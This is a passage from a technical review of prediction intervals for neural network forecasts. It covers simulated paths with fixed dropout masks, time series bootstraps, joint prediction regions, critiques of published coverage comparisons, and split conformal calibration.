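4. Treat the result as if it were an observation, move the inputs along by one date, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same network and fresh noise until the last date.
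5. Start again from step 1, a thousand times or so. The limits for each date are percentiles of the paths at that date.

R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* explains a simpler version in a popular R forecasting package. In the example, the package averages 20 small networks that predict lynx numbers in Canada from the previous eight values. By default it simulates 1,000 paths, all from the same fitted networks, so the intervals include noise but not model uncertainty.

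Leaving out the noise is worse. Take a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A shock adds 1 to the series when it arrives, 0.8 a step later, 0.64 after that, and so on. Even with the coefficient known exactly, the forecast error $h$ steps ahead has standard deviation

$$\sigma_h=\sqrt{1+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^{2(h-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-0.64^h}{0.36}} .$$

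The standard deviation of the forecast error rises from 1.00 at step 1 to 1.52 at step 4 and 1.66 at step 12, close to its limit of 1.67, which is the standard deviation of the series.

Suppose the forecaster estimates the coefficient $b$ from 100 observations and happens to get exactly 0.8, with a standard error of 0.06. If the latest value is 2, draws that vary only $b$ give forecasts of $2b^h$ for $h$ steps ahead.

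| Steps ahead | Error from noise | Spread of draws without noise | Coverage of their 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 12 | 1.66 | 0.19 | 16% |

The draws spread out for a few steps and then come back together, because they all approach the long-run mean of zero. An interval from these draws would be narrower at the twelfth month than at the fourth, even though the twelfth is harder to predict. If the latest value were 0, the draws would have no spread at any step.

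Paths also give intervals for totals. In the same example, the sum of the next twelve values has a standard deviation of 12.6 around its forecast. Drawing the twelve errors independently, each with the right standard deviation, would give 5.3. This is too low because errors persist from one step to the next, so they cancel less than independent errors would. A direct forecaster can avoid this underestimate by taking all twelve errors from the same past forecast date.

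### One mask for the whole path

Step 4 keeps the same network for the whole path instead of drawing a new one at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) compared both options for networks that predict how a physical system will respond to a series of actions. Its argument for keeping one network is that the system follows the same rules throughout, so whichever network is closest to the truth now will still be closest later. If each path keeps switching networks, the differences between networks can't compound.

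Suppose each network's one-step forecasts have a constant bias, which varies across networks with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the series with coefficient 0.8, model uncertainty then contributes the following standard deviations.

| Steps ahead | Same network throughout | New network at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

Redrawing turns a persistent error into extra noise. The total standard deviation at step 12, including the real noise, should be 2.17, but redrawing gives 1.74, so a nominal 95% interval covers 88% of outcomes.

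Redrawing can also make the interval too wide. If the coefficient is −0.8, the effects of a persistent error alternate in sign and largely cancel. At step 12 the contribution is 0.16 with one network and still 0.50 with redrawing.

Standard software draws a new dropout mask every time the network runs, so it is easy to change masks partway through a forecast by mistake. To avoid this, the forecaster has to store the mask and reuse it at every step. *Dropout MPC* (2024), which plans the movements of a controlled system, does this by treating each mask as a separate model of the system. Sampled variational weights also have to be stored and reused, while a bootstrapped network stays fixed once it is trained.

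*HopCast* (2025) tested sampled paths against two shortcuts. One passes only the mean forecast to the next step. The other pools all the networks' forecasts into one normal distribution at every step and draws the next values from it. On average, the sampled paths gave better-calibrated intervals than either shortcut. Pooling made the intervals too wide, but mixing the networks at each step makes them too narrow when the coefficient is 0.8, so a forecaster can't assume that mixing errs in a particular direction.

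### Resampling a time series

The bootstrap refits the network on resampled series. Drawing single observations at random destroys the order of the series, so the correlation between neighbouring values might fall from 0.8 to about zero. A network refitted on such a series forecasts the mean every time, because the latest value no longer helps to predict the next. Dadhe and Engell (2005), in *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks*, therefore resampled the residuals instead, which are close to independent if the network has captured the dependence between successive values.

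A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive values and joins them end to end. With blocks of twelve, eleven of every twelve neighbouring pairs stay together, so the correlation of 0.8 falls only to about 0.73. Longer blocks preserve more dependence, but a short series contains few distinct long blocks. The circular version lets a block that reaches the end of the series continue from the beginning, so the first and last values appear as often as the others.

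A forward bootstrap generates a new series from the fitted model. Wu and Politis used it with a model that predicts from the last $p$ values, and built prediction intervals from simulated forecast errors.

1. Fit the model and subtract the average residual from the residuals.
2. Start from a randomly chosen stretch of $p$ observed values. Run the model forward for the length of the original series, adding a random residual at each step.
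3. Refit the model on this new series.
4. Replace the last $p$ values of the new series with the values actually observed.
5. From there, simulate one future with the original model and random residuals, and forecast it with the refitted model. The future minus the forecast is one simulated forecast error.
6. Repeat many times, and add the percentiles of these errors to the original forecast.

Step 4 matters because the size of the error can depend on where the forecast starts. In the example with coefficient 0.8, an error in the coefficient has no effect when the latest value is 0 and a large effect when it is 5. An older method, the backward bootstrap, ran the model backwards from the latest observations so that every simulated series ended with those observations. Politis and Wu pointed out that a nonlinear model may have no backward form.

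Steps 5 and 6 extend the predictive root, the outcome minus its forecast, to several steps.

### Fixed and refitted models compared

Wu and Politis compared these intervals with plain quantile intervals on seven simulated models, with 5,000 repetitions each. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals five steps ahead, with average widths in parentheses, for a model on which both types did relatively badly. The forecast-error intervals here use predictive residuals, each of which comes from a model fitted without the corresponding observation.

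| Observations | Quantile interval | Forecast-error interval | Quantile interval, true model known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.3% (6.34) | 90.4% (7.72) | 94.7% (7.23) |
| 100 | 90.4% (6.67) | 92.2% (7.25) | 94.9% (7.23) |
| 400 | 93.9% (7.03) | 94.1% (7.16) | 95.0% (7.23) |

The standard errors are at most half a percentage point, so the gap at 50 observations is real, but the gap at 400 could be due to chance. Predictive residuals account for part of the gain. With 50 observations, using them alone raised the quantile interval's coverage to 87.2%, while simulating forecast errors with ordinary residuals raised it to 88.6%.

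Wu and Politis's quantile intervals come from paths that all use the same fitted model, so they leave out the uncertainty in its parameters. Percentiles of paths from refitted models would include that uncertainty, so these figures are not evidence against taking intervals from plain percentiles.

Dadhe and Engell compared two ways of simulating forecast paths with neural networks. They generated 200 observations from a network with two hidden units, based on a biochemical reactor, and trained networks of the same form on them. Both methods added noise at each step of every path, but one used the original network for all the paths, while the other used one of 199 refits for each path. With normal noise, refitting raised the coverage of nominal 95% percentile intervals from 91.1% to 95.6% five steps ahead, and from 89.9% to 92.0% twenty steps ahead.

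Dadhe and Engell also compared percentile and reflected intervals under asymmetric noise. At 20 steps ahead, the nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 98.2% for the percentile method and 88.3% for the reflected one. This puzzled them because the literature had led them to expect the reflected interval to do better. A likely reason for the result is that their formula reflects the noise as well as the estimation error.

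Refitting can make intervals much wider when the series is short. In another of Wu and Politis's models, the series follows different rules above and below zero, so each set of coefficients is estimated from only part of the data. With 50 observations, some refits came close to being unstable, and their paths ran far from the data. Five steps ahead, the forecast-error intervals had 93.8% coverage and an average width of 9.03. Quantile intervals with predictive residuals had 92.1% coverage and an average width of 5.99, and many forecasters would prefer these narrower intervals. Wu and Politis also reran simulations that gave abnormally large or small predictions, so the problem could be worse in practice.

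In all these tests the fitted model had the same form as the true one, which is rarely the case with real data. None of these methods allows for drift in the series after training.

### A block bootstrap with nearest neighbours

Srisuradetchai and Kamlangdee (2026), in *Time Series Forecast Intervals Using Circular Bootstrapped Training Simulation*, applied the block bootstrap to a nearest-neighbour forecaster, which finds the $K$ past stretches most similar to the recent values and averages what followed them. They resampled the residuals in circular blocks of twelve months, added these to the fitted values to make new series, and repeated the forecast on each. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these forecasts were the interval limits.

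They tested the method on twelve series, including unemployment, beer production and airline passengers. Average coverage was 93%, compared with 97% for SARIMA, a standard linear model for seasonal series, and 67% for a recurrent network with dropout. The nearest-neighbour intervals had a better interval score than SARIMA's on eleven of the twelve series. But each test covered a single year, so one miss changes a monthly series' coverage by eight points, and all twelve months were forecast from the same date. The dropout network's shortfall is too large for this to explain, but the difference between 93% and 97% means little.

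The theory is less convincing than the results. The method adds no noise to the final forecasts. Some noise enters through the neighbours' resampled outcomes, but averaging over $K$ of them leaves only about $1/K$ of its variance. Srisuradetchai and Kamlangdee sketched a proof that coverage approaches 95% in long series, assuming that $K$ grows without limit. But then the noise would average out completely, and it is hard to see how the percentiles could match those of a new outcome. As they describe it, the method also looks for matches to resampled recent values, whereas the forward bootstrap uses the observed ones. This adds spread, which may have made up for some of the missing noise.

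### Covering the whole path

All the coverage figures so far treat each date separately. If twelve 90% intervals each contain their outcome independently of the others, the chance that all twelve do is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. Separate intervals are fine for setting each month's stock, but a manager who wants to know how high demand might go at any time in the year needs a joint region, a set of intervals that contains the entire path with the stated probability.

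Dependence between the errors usually raises the 28%, because a path that stays inside one interval is more likely to stay inside the next. A forecaster who doesn't know the dependence can still keep the chance of a miss anywhere on the path within 10% by dividing that 10% by twelve and using 99.2% intervals. With normal errors, these intervals extend 2.64 standard errors on either side of the forecast instead of 1.64, which is wider than necessary when the errors move together.

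Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, used the bootstrap to find the right multiplier.

1. Simulate a series and its future, refit the model, and record the forecast errors at all $H$ steps.
2. Divide each error by the estimated standard error for its own step, which in the example with coefficient 0.8 is $\sigma_h$.
3. Keep only the largest of the $H$ ratios, ignoring signs.
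4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and let $d$ be the 90th percentile of these largest ratios.
5. The interval at step $h$ is the forecast plus or minus $d$ times the standard error for that step.

A path leaves the region exactly when its largest ratio exceeds $d$, which should happen 10% of the time. All the steps share one multiplier, so the path is about equally likely to leave the region at any of them.

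Wolf and Wunderli tested this on simulated series, including some that did not follow the fitted model. The table shows the share of paths that fell entirely inside nominal 90% intervals, for two kinds of series with 100 observations.

| Steps | Independent misses | Weak dependence: separate | Weak dependence: joint | Strong dependence: separate | Strong dependence: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
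| 6 | 53% | 52.9% | 88.7% | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| 12 | 28% | 31.5% | 89.0% | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| 24 | 8% | 12.0% | 87.5% | 49.5% | 89.6% |

Over twelve steps, the joint regions were 59% wider than the separate intervals under weak dependence and 42% wider under strong dependence. A forecaster may find them too wide, even with a guarantee that covers every month. Wolf and Wunderli therefore also allowed for a few misses, by recording the second- or third-largest ratio in step 3. Under weak dependence, a region that permits two misses in twelve had an average width of 3.9, compared with 3.7 for the separate intervals and 5.9 for the strict region.

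An earlier method discards the 10% of simulated paths furthest from the point forecast and draws an envelope around the rest. In Wolf and Wunderli's tests, its coverage over twelve steps ranged from 83.5% to 93.2%, compared with 88.5% to 90.5% for their own strict regions. They objected that nobody had proved the earlier method valid, and that it uses percentiles in the direction Hall called backwards.

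With dropout or variational weights, a forecaster can compute a multiplier from the simulated paths. At each date, the forecaster divides a path's distance from the average path by the standard deviation of the paths at that date. The multiplier depends on how the steps move together, so it is only as accurate as the simulated dependence. Drawing a new dropout mask at every step would distort it, even if the interval for each separate date looked reasonable.

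## Measured coverage in side-by-side tests

Several research teams have run two or more of these methods on the same data and counted how often the outcomes fell inside the intervals, to see which method's coverage came closest to nominal. The ranking often depends more on how the team handled the outcome noise than on how it produced the draws.

### Dropout and the bootstrap on simulated data

Calvo-Pardo and colleagues simulated two problems, each with five correlated inputs. In the problem they call linear, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs and some of their products, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, a small neural network generates the outcomes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. They trained on 1,200 observations, tested on 300, and made 30, 50 or 70 draws for each forecast. They compared dropout and pairs resampling with their own method,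 which picks random masks before training and trains a separate network for each one.

In their results, the rows labelled "Cov" contain miss rates rather than coverage, so a value of 0.04 for a 95% interval means that 4% of the outcomes fell outside it. The table gives the results for the linear problem with 70 draws. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues didn't report widths, so the last column gives lower limits on them, calculated from their formulas.

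| Method | Missed by 95% intervals | Missed by 90% intervals | Mean squared error | 95% interval at least this wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, keep probability 0.995 | 4% | 7% | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Dropout, 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Dropout, 0.95 | 0% | 1% | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Dropout, 0.9 | 1% | 2% | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Dropout, 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Bootstrap | 4% | 8% | 1.7 | 5.2 |

With 30 draws, the bootstrap's 95% intervals missed 3% of outcomes instead of 4%. That difference is only three outcomes and is smaller than the standard error of 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

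Both methods used the normal approximation, so this test doesn't assess percentile limits. Each interval is the mean forecast plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}}},$$

where the noise variance is the mean squared error on the 300 test outcomes. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues then counted how many of those same 300 outcomes fell inside.

This makes good coverage almost automatic. If the errors are normal, 95% of them lie within 1.96 times their root mean square, however bad the forecasts are. Whatever their distribution, no more than $1/1.96^2$, or 26%, can lie further out. In real use, a forecaster doesn't know the future outcomes and so can't set the width this way.

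The miss rates in the other problem give little information about the methods' accuracy or the width of their intervals. With 70 draws, dropout and the bootstrap both missed 4% of outcomes at the 95% level and 8% at the 90% level, but dropout's mean squared error was 20.2 and the bootstrap's was 4.4. The dropout intervals must have been at least 17.6 wide and the bootstrap intervals at least 8.2. Someone who knew the true function would have needed a width of only 2.7.

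The test provides even less evidence about whether bootstrap draws have the right spread. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues centred the interval on the refitted networks' average forecast and divided the variance of the draws by the number of draws, assuming that the networks' errors are unrelated. With 70 draws, this removes almost all of that variance, so the interval is practically the average forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the test error. The assumption is also doubtful, because all the refits share the errors of the original sample.

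The dropout intervals included the full variance of the draws, which explains the pattern in the table. When the keep probability is near 1, the draws hardly vary, so the test error alone sets the width and coverage is close to nominal. At 0.8, the draws add a lot to the width. If the errors are normal, a miss rate below 0.5% at the 90% level requires a dropout variance roughly twice the mean squared error. The 95% intervals would then have been about 17 wide, whereas a width of 3.9 would have been enough if the true function were known.

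Calvo-Pardo and colleagues concluded that choosing the dropout rate with the best accuracy also gives the right coverage. In their data, the intervals from the two most accurate settings missed 4% of the time. These settings also had the least dropout, and with so little dropout the test error guarantees roughly the right coverage. The network had only five hidden units, so it unsurprisingly forecast best with almost no dropout. The conclusion may not hold for a large network that is most accurate at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2.

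### Two bootstrap intervals on eleven datasets

Contarino and colleagues used ten standard regression datasets, ranging in size from 308 observations of yachts to 515,345 songs, and a set of images in which the network estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. For each dataset, they set aside 100 random observations and built nominal 95% intervals for them from the rest, without using the outcomes they had set aside. They repeated this ten times.

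Four of the 20 algorithms were bootstraps. One used the percentile method that adds a past error to each draw, with 1,000 resamples. The other three used the normal approximation with 100, 500 or 1,000 resamples. The remaining 16 algorithms set the interval width directly from the networks' errors on known outcomes, and 14 of these used held-out data.

The table compares the percentile method with the 500-resample normal approximation. Widths are multiples of the narrowest average width that any of the 20 algorithms achieved on the same dataset, although some of the narrowest intervals had coverage below 95%.

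| Dataset | Coverage, percentile | Coverage, normal | Width, percentile | Width, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 97.8% | 98.4% | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Wine quality | 96.8% | 96.9% | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Concrete strength | 98.1% | 98.7% | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Energy efficiency | 97.9% | 98.1% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 98.9% | 99.2% | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Naval engines | 100% | 100% | 1.16 | 1.43 |
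| Power plant | 95.0% | 98.3% | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Protein structure | 97.9% | 97.1% | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Yachts | 98.5% | 99.0% | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| Song release years | 94.8% | 93.9% | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Rotated digits | 99.6% | 100% | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The version with 1,000 resamples would be more natural to compare with the percentile method, but its figures seem to come from different test sets. On the robot-arm data, its intervals were 5% wider than those from 500 resamples, yet they covered 97.3% of outcomes instead of 99.2%. Its interval width on the song data also matches what Contarino and colleagues reported for an earlier experiment with different splits.

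Both bootstraps cover too much on most datasets, by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the percentile method and 3.1 for the normal approximation. With 1,000 test outcomes per dataset, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the excess. Part of it comes from counting model error twice. The normal approximation also overcovers because it centres the interval on the average of hundreds of networks but estimates the noise from the errors of single networks. Single networks trained on resamples forecast less accurately than their average, so the interval is too wide.

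The yacht data are the extreme case. Setting aside 100 observations for testing leaves 208, and a typical resample contains only about 131 different ones. Networks trained on so few examples make large errors, and their intervals were more than twice as wide as the narrowest.

On the power-plant and digit data, the percentile intervals were 20% and 24% narrower than the normal ones and still covered at least 95%. This is probably because a few very large errors inflate the standard deviation, which widens the normal interval, but barely move the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. On the protein and song data, the percentile intervals were slightly wider and covered slightly more, so neither method is clearly better there. The percentile method therefore has an advantage on some datasets and little disadvantage on most of the others, provided the forecaster has enough computing time for 1,000 refits.

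Coverage also depended on the network's design. In the earlier experiment, Contarino and colleagues tried 54 combinations of depth, width and activation function (the transformation each unit applies) on each of the ten standard datasets. The combination significantly affected the normal-approximation bootstrap's coverage on most of these datasets. The most accurate network did not give the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage on any of the eleven datasets, so a forecaster who picks a network by its point forecasts can't assume that it also gives the best intervals.

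The excess coverage was useful for some groups of cases. Homes beside the Charles River make up 8% of the Boston test cases and cost more than the others. The normal-approximation intervals covered 95.1% of them and 98.7% of the rest. Two of the methods that set their width from held-out errors had average coverage closer to 95%, but covered only 79% and 86% of the riverside homes. These percentages are rough because there were only 81 riverside test cases, including repeats of the same homes, but the gap between 95% and 79% is still large.

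This experiment didn't include dropout or variational weights, so it can't rank the bootstrap against them.

### Turbine gas temperature

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on data from Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. Turbine gas temperature tends to rise as an engine wears, so an unexpectedly high reading is a reason to inspect the engine. The networks estimated the temperature from three shaft speeds and two pressures measured at the same moment. The team used 122 engines for training and validation and tested nominal 95% intervals on six others.

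Two of the five methods were dropout and what the team called a bootstrap. A third used held-out errors to set a single margin, which it put around every estimate. A fourth trained a network to output a mean and a variance, and used a small ensemble to account for model uncertainty. The fifth trained a network to output the interval's two limits directly, with a loss that rewards narrow intervals and penalises values that fall outside them.

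The root mean squared error in the table is calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the absolute errors. The last column is 3.92 times that error, which is the width a constant-width interval would need for 95% coverage if the errors were normal with mean zero.

| Method | Coverage | Average width (°C) | Root mean squared error (°C) | Constant width needed for 95% (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
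| Dropout | 96% | 70.6 | 11.8 | 46 |
| "Bootstrap" of ten networks | 35% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 29 |
| Constant margin | 94% | 32.2 | 8.6 | 34 |
| Mean and variance outputs | 96% | 37.1 | 8.5 | 33 |
| Direct limits | 98% | 39.7 | 9.4 | 37 |

The 35% coverage attributed to the bootstrap came from a deep ensemble of ten networks trained on identical data, without resampling. The team describes adding a noise variance from validation errors, but an interval 6.8 degrees wide can't include it. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 7.4 degrees, a margin of 3.4 degrees either side covers 35% of outcomes, exactly the coverage they reported. The intervals therefore failed because they left out the noise, and the result can't be used to judge resampling.

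The ensemble's reported overall results may describe only the climb phase. They are almost identical to its climb results, including the mean absolute error of 6.07 degrees. Its errors in takeoff and cruise were smaller, so the overall average should be below 6.07.

Dropout's coverage was much higher, at 96%, but its intervals were 50% wider than a constant interval would have needed to be. The results for separate flight phases suggest that the extra width was not where it was needed. If it had been, the intervals would have covered nearly everything.

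| Phase | Dropout coverage | Dropout width (°C) | Constant-margin coverage | Constant-margin width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 53% | 19.3 | 100% | 37.4 |
| Climb | 100% | 63.5 | 99% | 37.9 |
| Cruise | 100% | 46.8 | 100% | 37.9 |

Dropout's overall width of 70.6 is larger than the average for any phase, so these rows can't be a simple breakdown of the overall result, but the phases still differ sharply. During takeoff the dropout intervals were about half as wide as the constant margin and missed nearly half the readings, although dropout's errors there were larger. Errors of that size would need intervals about 34 degrees wide, so the noise term was probably missing or far too small in these intervals as well. Barry-Straume and colleagues describe dropout and the ensemble as "epistemic-only mechanisms" when they discuss takeoff.

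The dropout rate they used is also unclear. Their description of the method gives 0.2, but their list of selected settings gives 4%. The rate affects the interval width: if the network's contributions stayed the same, the spread at 0.2 would be about 2.4 times the spread at 0.04.

The team ranked the methods by a coverage-width criterion. For average width $W$ and coverage $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{CWC}=\begin{cases}W & \text{if } c\ge 0.95,\\ W\left(1+e^{-\eta(c-0.95)}\right) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

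where $\eta$ sets the severity of the penalty and lower values are better. The criterion jumps at 95%. A method that covers 95.0% scores its width, and one that covers 94.9% scores more than twice its width. This jump accounts for most of the gap between the constant margin, which scored 87, and the network with a variance output, which scored 37 and came first.

With six test engines, the difference between 94% and 96% coverage could easily be chance. The interval score has no such jump. If the errors are normal and each method's width is treated as constant, the scores are about 40 for the constant margin and 41 for the variance output. The constant margin, which was set from held-out errors, therefore did about as well overall as the winner and much better than dropout.

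### Crash simulations

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* tested intervals with no noise term on networks trained to imitate a physics simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier. Leaving out the noise term makes sense here because the simulation gives essentially the same output every time for the same design, so the prediction errors come from the networks alone.

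The training data were 85 simulated crashes, which differed in the thickness of the beam's two steel parts. The test followed one point on the front of the beam through 101 time steps in each of five further crashes. The intervals were the mean of the draws plus or minus two standard deviations, so nominal coverage was about 95%. The dropout network learned its dropout rates, which ended between 0.08 and 0.14, and made 50 forward passes. The alternative was an ensemble of ten networks trained on the same crashes.

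| Test crash | Dropout coverage | Dropout width (mm) | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble width (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 14.5 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 37 | 100% | 14.3 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 33 | 100% | 14.1 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 5 | 100% | 12.6 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 83 | 100% | 15.3 | 65% | 10.0 |

The ensemble's forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% against 4.5% for dropout, but its intervals contained the true value at only 42% of the time steps. Nine of its ten networks reached almost the same solution and had the same error, so their predictions for crashes 16 and 37 were close together but wrong.

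The tenth network trained badly, and its disagreement with the others widened the intervals on the remaining three crashes. If nine networks agree and one differs from them by $d$, the standard deviation of the ten is $0.3d$ and their average lies $0.1d$ from the nine. A margin of two standard deviations extends $0.6d$ from the average, only two thirds of the way to the tenth network. So much of the ensemble's coverage came from one poor network, and the result would presumably have been worse without it.

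The test is too small to show whether dropout's 100% coverage is too high for a nominal 95%. The 101 time steps of one crash form a smooth curve, so their errors are strongly dependent. In the extreme case where each curve is either entirely inside or entirely outside the interval, all five curves would be inside 77% of the time if the true coverage were 95%.

There is less evidence that dropout's intervals are wider for harder cases. Its widest interval was for the crash with the largest error, but its narrowest was for crash 5, which had the third-largest of the five errors. The study lists crash 5's steel thickness as 2.79 mm, above the stated range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm for that part. If the listing is right, dropout gave its narrowest interval to the design furthest outside the range, where an interval should widen. This would agree with the earlier finding that a lack of data doesn't directly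 increase dropout's spread.

This comparison did not include a real bootstrap. Refitting the networks on resampled designs would have made their predictions vary more, because each network would have learned from about 54 distinct crashes instead of 85. The added variation may or may not have been enough to cover the error the networks shared.

### Variational weights beside the other methods

None of the four tests above measured coverage for explicit variational weights. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues listed point errors for a 2011 variational method, dropout and five-network ensembles on ten standard datasets. Dropout had a smaller error than the variational method on eight datasets and the same error, to two decimals, on the other two. But the variational method is older than Bayes by Backprop, and point errors don't show how good the intervals are.

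Toure and colleagues came closest to a three-way comparison, but they used an ensemble of five networks instead of a bootstrap. Both of their variational methods came nearer to nominal coverage than dropout did. Statnett's variational network gave 80% intervals that covered 76% of outcomes. Statnett compared it with decision trees and margins from past errors, but not with dropout or the bootstrap.

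Coverage figures from different studies can't be used to rank the three methods, because they vary too much even for dropout alone. Dropout's nominal 90% intervals covered 33% of outcomes when Toure and colleagues left out the noise, while its nominal 95% intervals covered 99% in *Beyond Car Sharing*. That spread is far larger than any plausible difference between dropout and the other two methods. Ranking all three would require testing them on the same data and network, with the same treatment of the noise.

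### How good average coverage can hide errors

A bad method can pass even a test that meets those conditions. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes argued in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) that coverage on a single test set is at best an average, so intervals that are too wide can make up for ones that are too narrow. Coverage also measures only the total uncertainty, so an overestimate of the noise can hide an underestimate of model uncertainty.

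Both errors can occur together. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 at nine inputs out of ten, and of 2 at the tenth, where training data are scarce. A forecaster uses a faulty method whose draws have no spread at all, and estimates the noise variance from held-out errors. The estimate is

$$0.9\,(1+0.25)+0.1\,(1+4)=1.625,$$

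so every 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{1.625}=2.50$ either side of the forecast. The table compares this with intervals that use the correct variance at each input, for normal errors.

| Interval | Coverage, common inputs | Coverage, rare inputs | Average coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws with no spread | 97.5% | 73.6% | 95.1% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Correct variances | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4.8 | 5.8 |

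The faulty method misses a quarter of the outcomes at the rare inputs, and its draws contribute nothing. Yet its average coverage is almost perfect and its intervals are only 4% wider on average than the correct ones, so anyone who looked at just these two figures would accept it. The interval score differs more, by 14%, but doesn't locate the problem.

Sluijterman and colleagues propose checking coverage separately at every input on simulated datasets, as they did for their bootstrapped ensembles. However, a method may behave differently on real data than on the simulated version.

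With real data, a forecaster can at least sort the test cases by interval width and compare coverage in the narrowest third with coverage in the widest third. If the width follows the actual uncertainty, the two should be about equal. The dropout intervals for turbine temperature would probably fail this check, since the flight phase with the narrowest intervals had by far the lowest coverage. The check doesn't work for a method that gives every case the same width, so the forecaster also needs groups that don't depend on the interval, such as flight phase or distance from the training data.

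### What each test compared

| Test | Methods compared | Noise in the intervals | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvo-Pardo and colleagues | Dropout, pairs bootstrap | Mean squared error on the test outcomes themselves | High dropout rates can make intervals far too wide. The miss rates don't show which method's draws have the right spread. |
| Contarino and colleagues | Percentile and normal-approximation bootstraps, 16 methods based on the networks' errors, mostly on held-out data | Errors on observations left out of each resample | Both bootstraps usually cover too much. Percentile limits are sometimes much narrower. |
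| Barry-Straume and colleagues | Dropout, ten networks on the same data, three others | Apparently missing for the ten networks, doubtful for dropout | An ensemble without noise covers far too little. A constant margin can do better than dropout. |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* | Dropout, ten networks on the same data | None, and hardly any in the outcome | Networks trained on the same data can share an error that their spread doesn't show. Five test crashes are too few to judge dropout's calibration. |
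| Toure and colleagues | Two variational methods, dropout, five-network ensemble | The network's own estimate, in every draw | Variational weights came closest to nominal coverage, but the encoders also differed between methods. |
| Statnett | Variational weights, decision trees, margins from past errors | An asymmetric distribution that depends on the inputs | Variational weights did worse than decision trees on flows with hard limits. |

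## Whether held-out errors should set the width

None of the three methods guarantees that a 90% interval will contain 90% of outcomes in a finite sample. The spread of the draws depends on the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout, on the prior and the assumed independence of the weights in the variational method, and on how well resampling imitates new data in the bootstrap. A forecaster can check the intervals' coverage on held-out outcomes, which the network has never seen. The argument for correction is that the forecaster should use the draws to set the intervals' relative widths and the held-out outcomes to set their overall scale.

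### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns held-out errors into an interval without assuming a distribution for them.

1. Set aside $n$ observations as a calibration set, and train the network on the rest.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast, such as the absolute error $|y-\hat f(x)|$, and compute it for every calibration observation.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
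4. For a new input, the interval contains every value whose score would be at most $q$. With the absolute error, that is $\hat f(x)\pm q$.

With 199 calibration points and a 90% target, $k=0.9\times200=180$, so $q$ is the 180th smallest score.

The guarantee needs the calibration observations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The standard proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out in a few lines, uses only the rank of the new score. The calibration set played no part in training, so the scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$, so

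$$P(\text{new outcome is inside})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

In the example, the outcome falls inside the interval for 180 of the 200 possible ranks, which is exactly 90%. The method requires neither an accurate network nor a particular error distribution. Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, and ties can only raise it.

The "+1" matters in small calibration sets. With 20 scores, the ordinary 90th percentile is the 18th smallest, which gives coverage of $18/21$, or 86%. The rule above takes the 19th and gives 90.5%. With fewer than nine scores, $k$ exceeds $n$, and the only interval with guaranteed 90% coverage is infinitely wide.

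### Scoring outcomes against the draws

The absolute error gives every input the same margin. To use the draws, let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be their 5th and 95th percentiles, and score each outcome by its distance outside them:

$$s(x,y)=\max\{a(x)-y,\;y-b(x)\},\qquad\text{interval: }[a(x)-q,\;b(x)+q].$$

If the percentiles are 90 and 110, an outcome of 113 scores 3 and one of 108 scores −2. With $q=4$, the corrected interval is 86 to 114. When the raw intervals cover too many outcomes, $q$ is negative and the correction narrows them.

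Another option is to divide each error by the standard deviation of the draws at that input. The correction then multiplies widths instead of adding to them. Both versions have the same guarantee, but their intervals can differ a lot.

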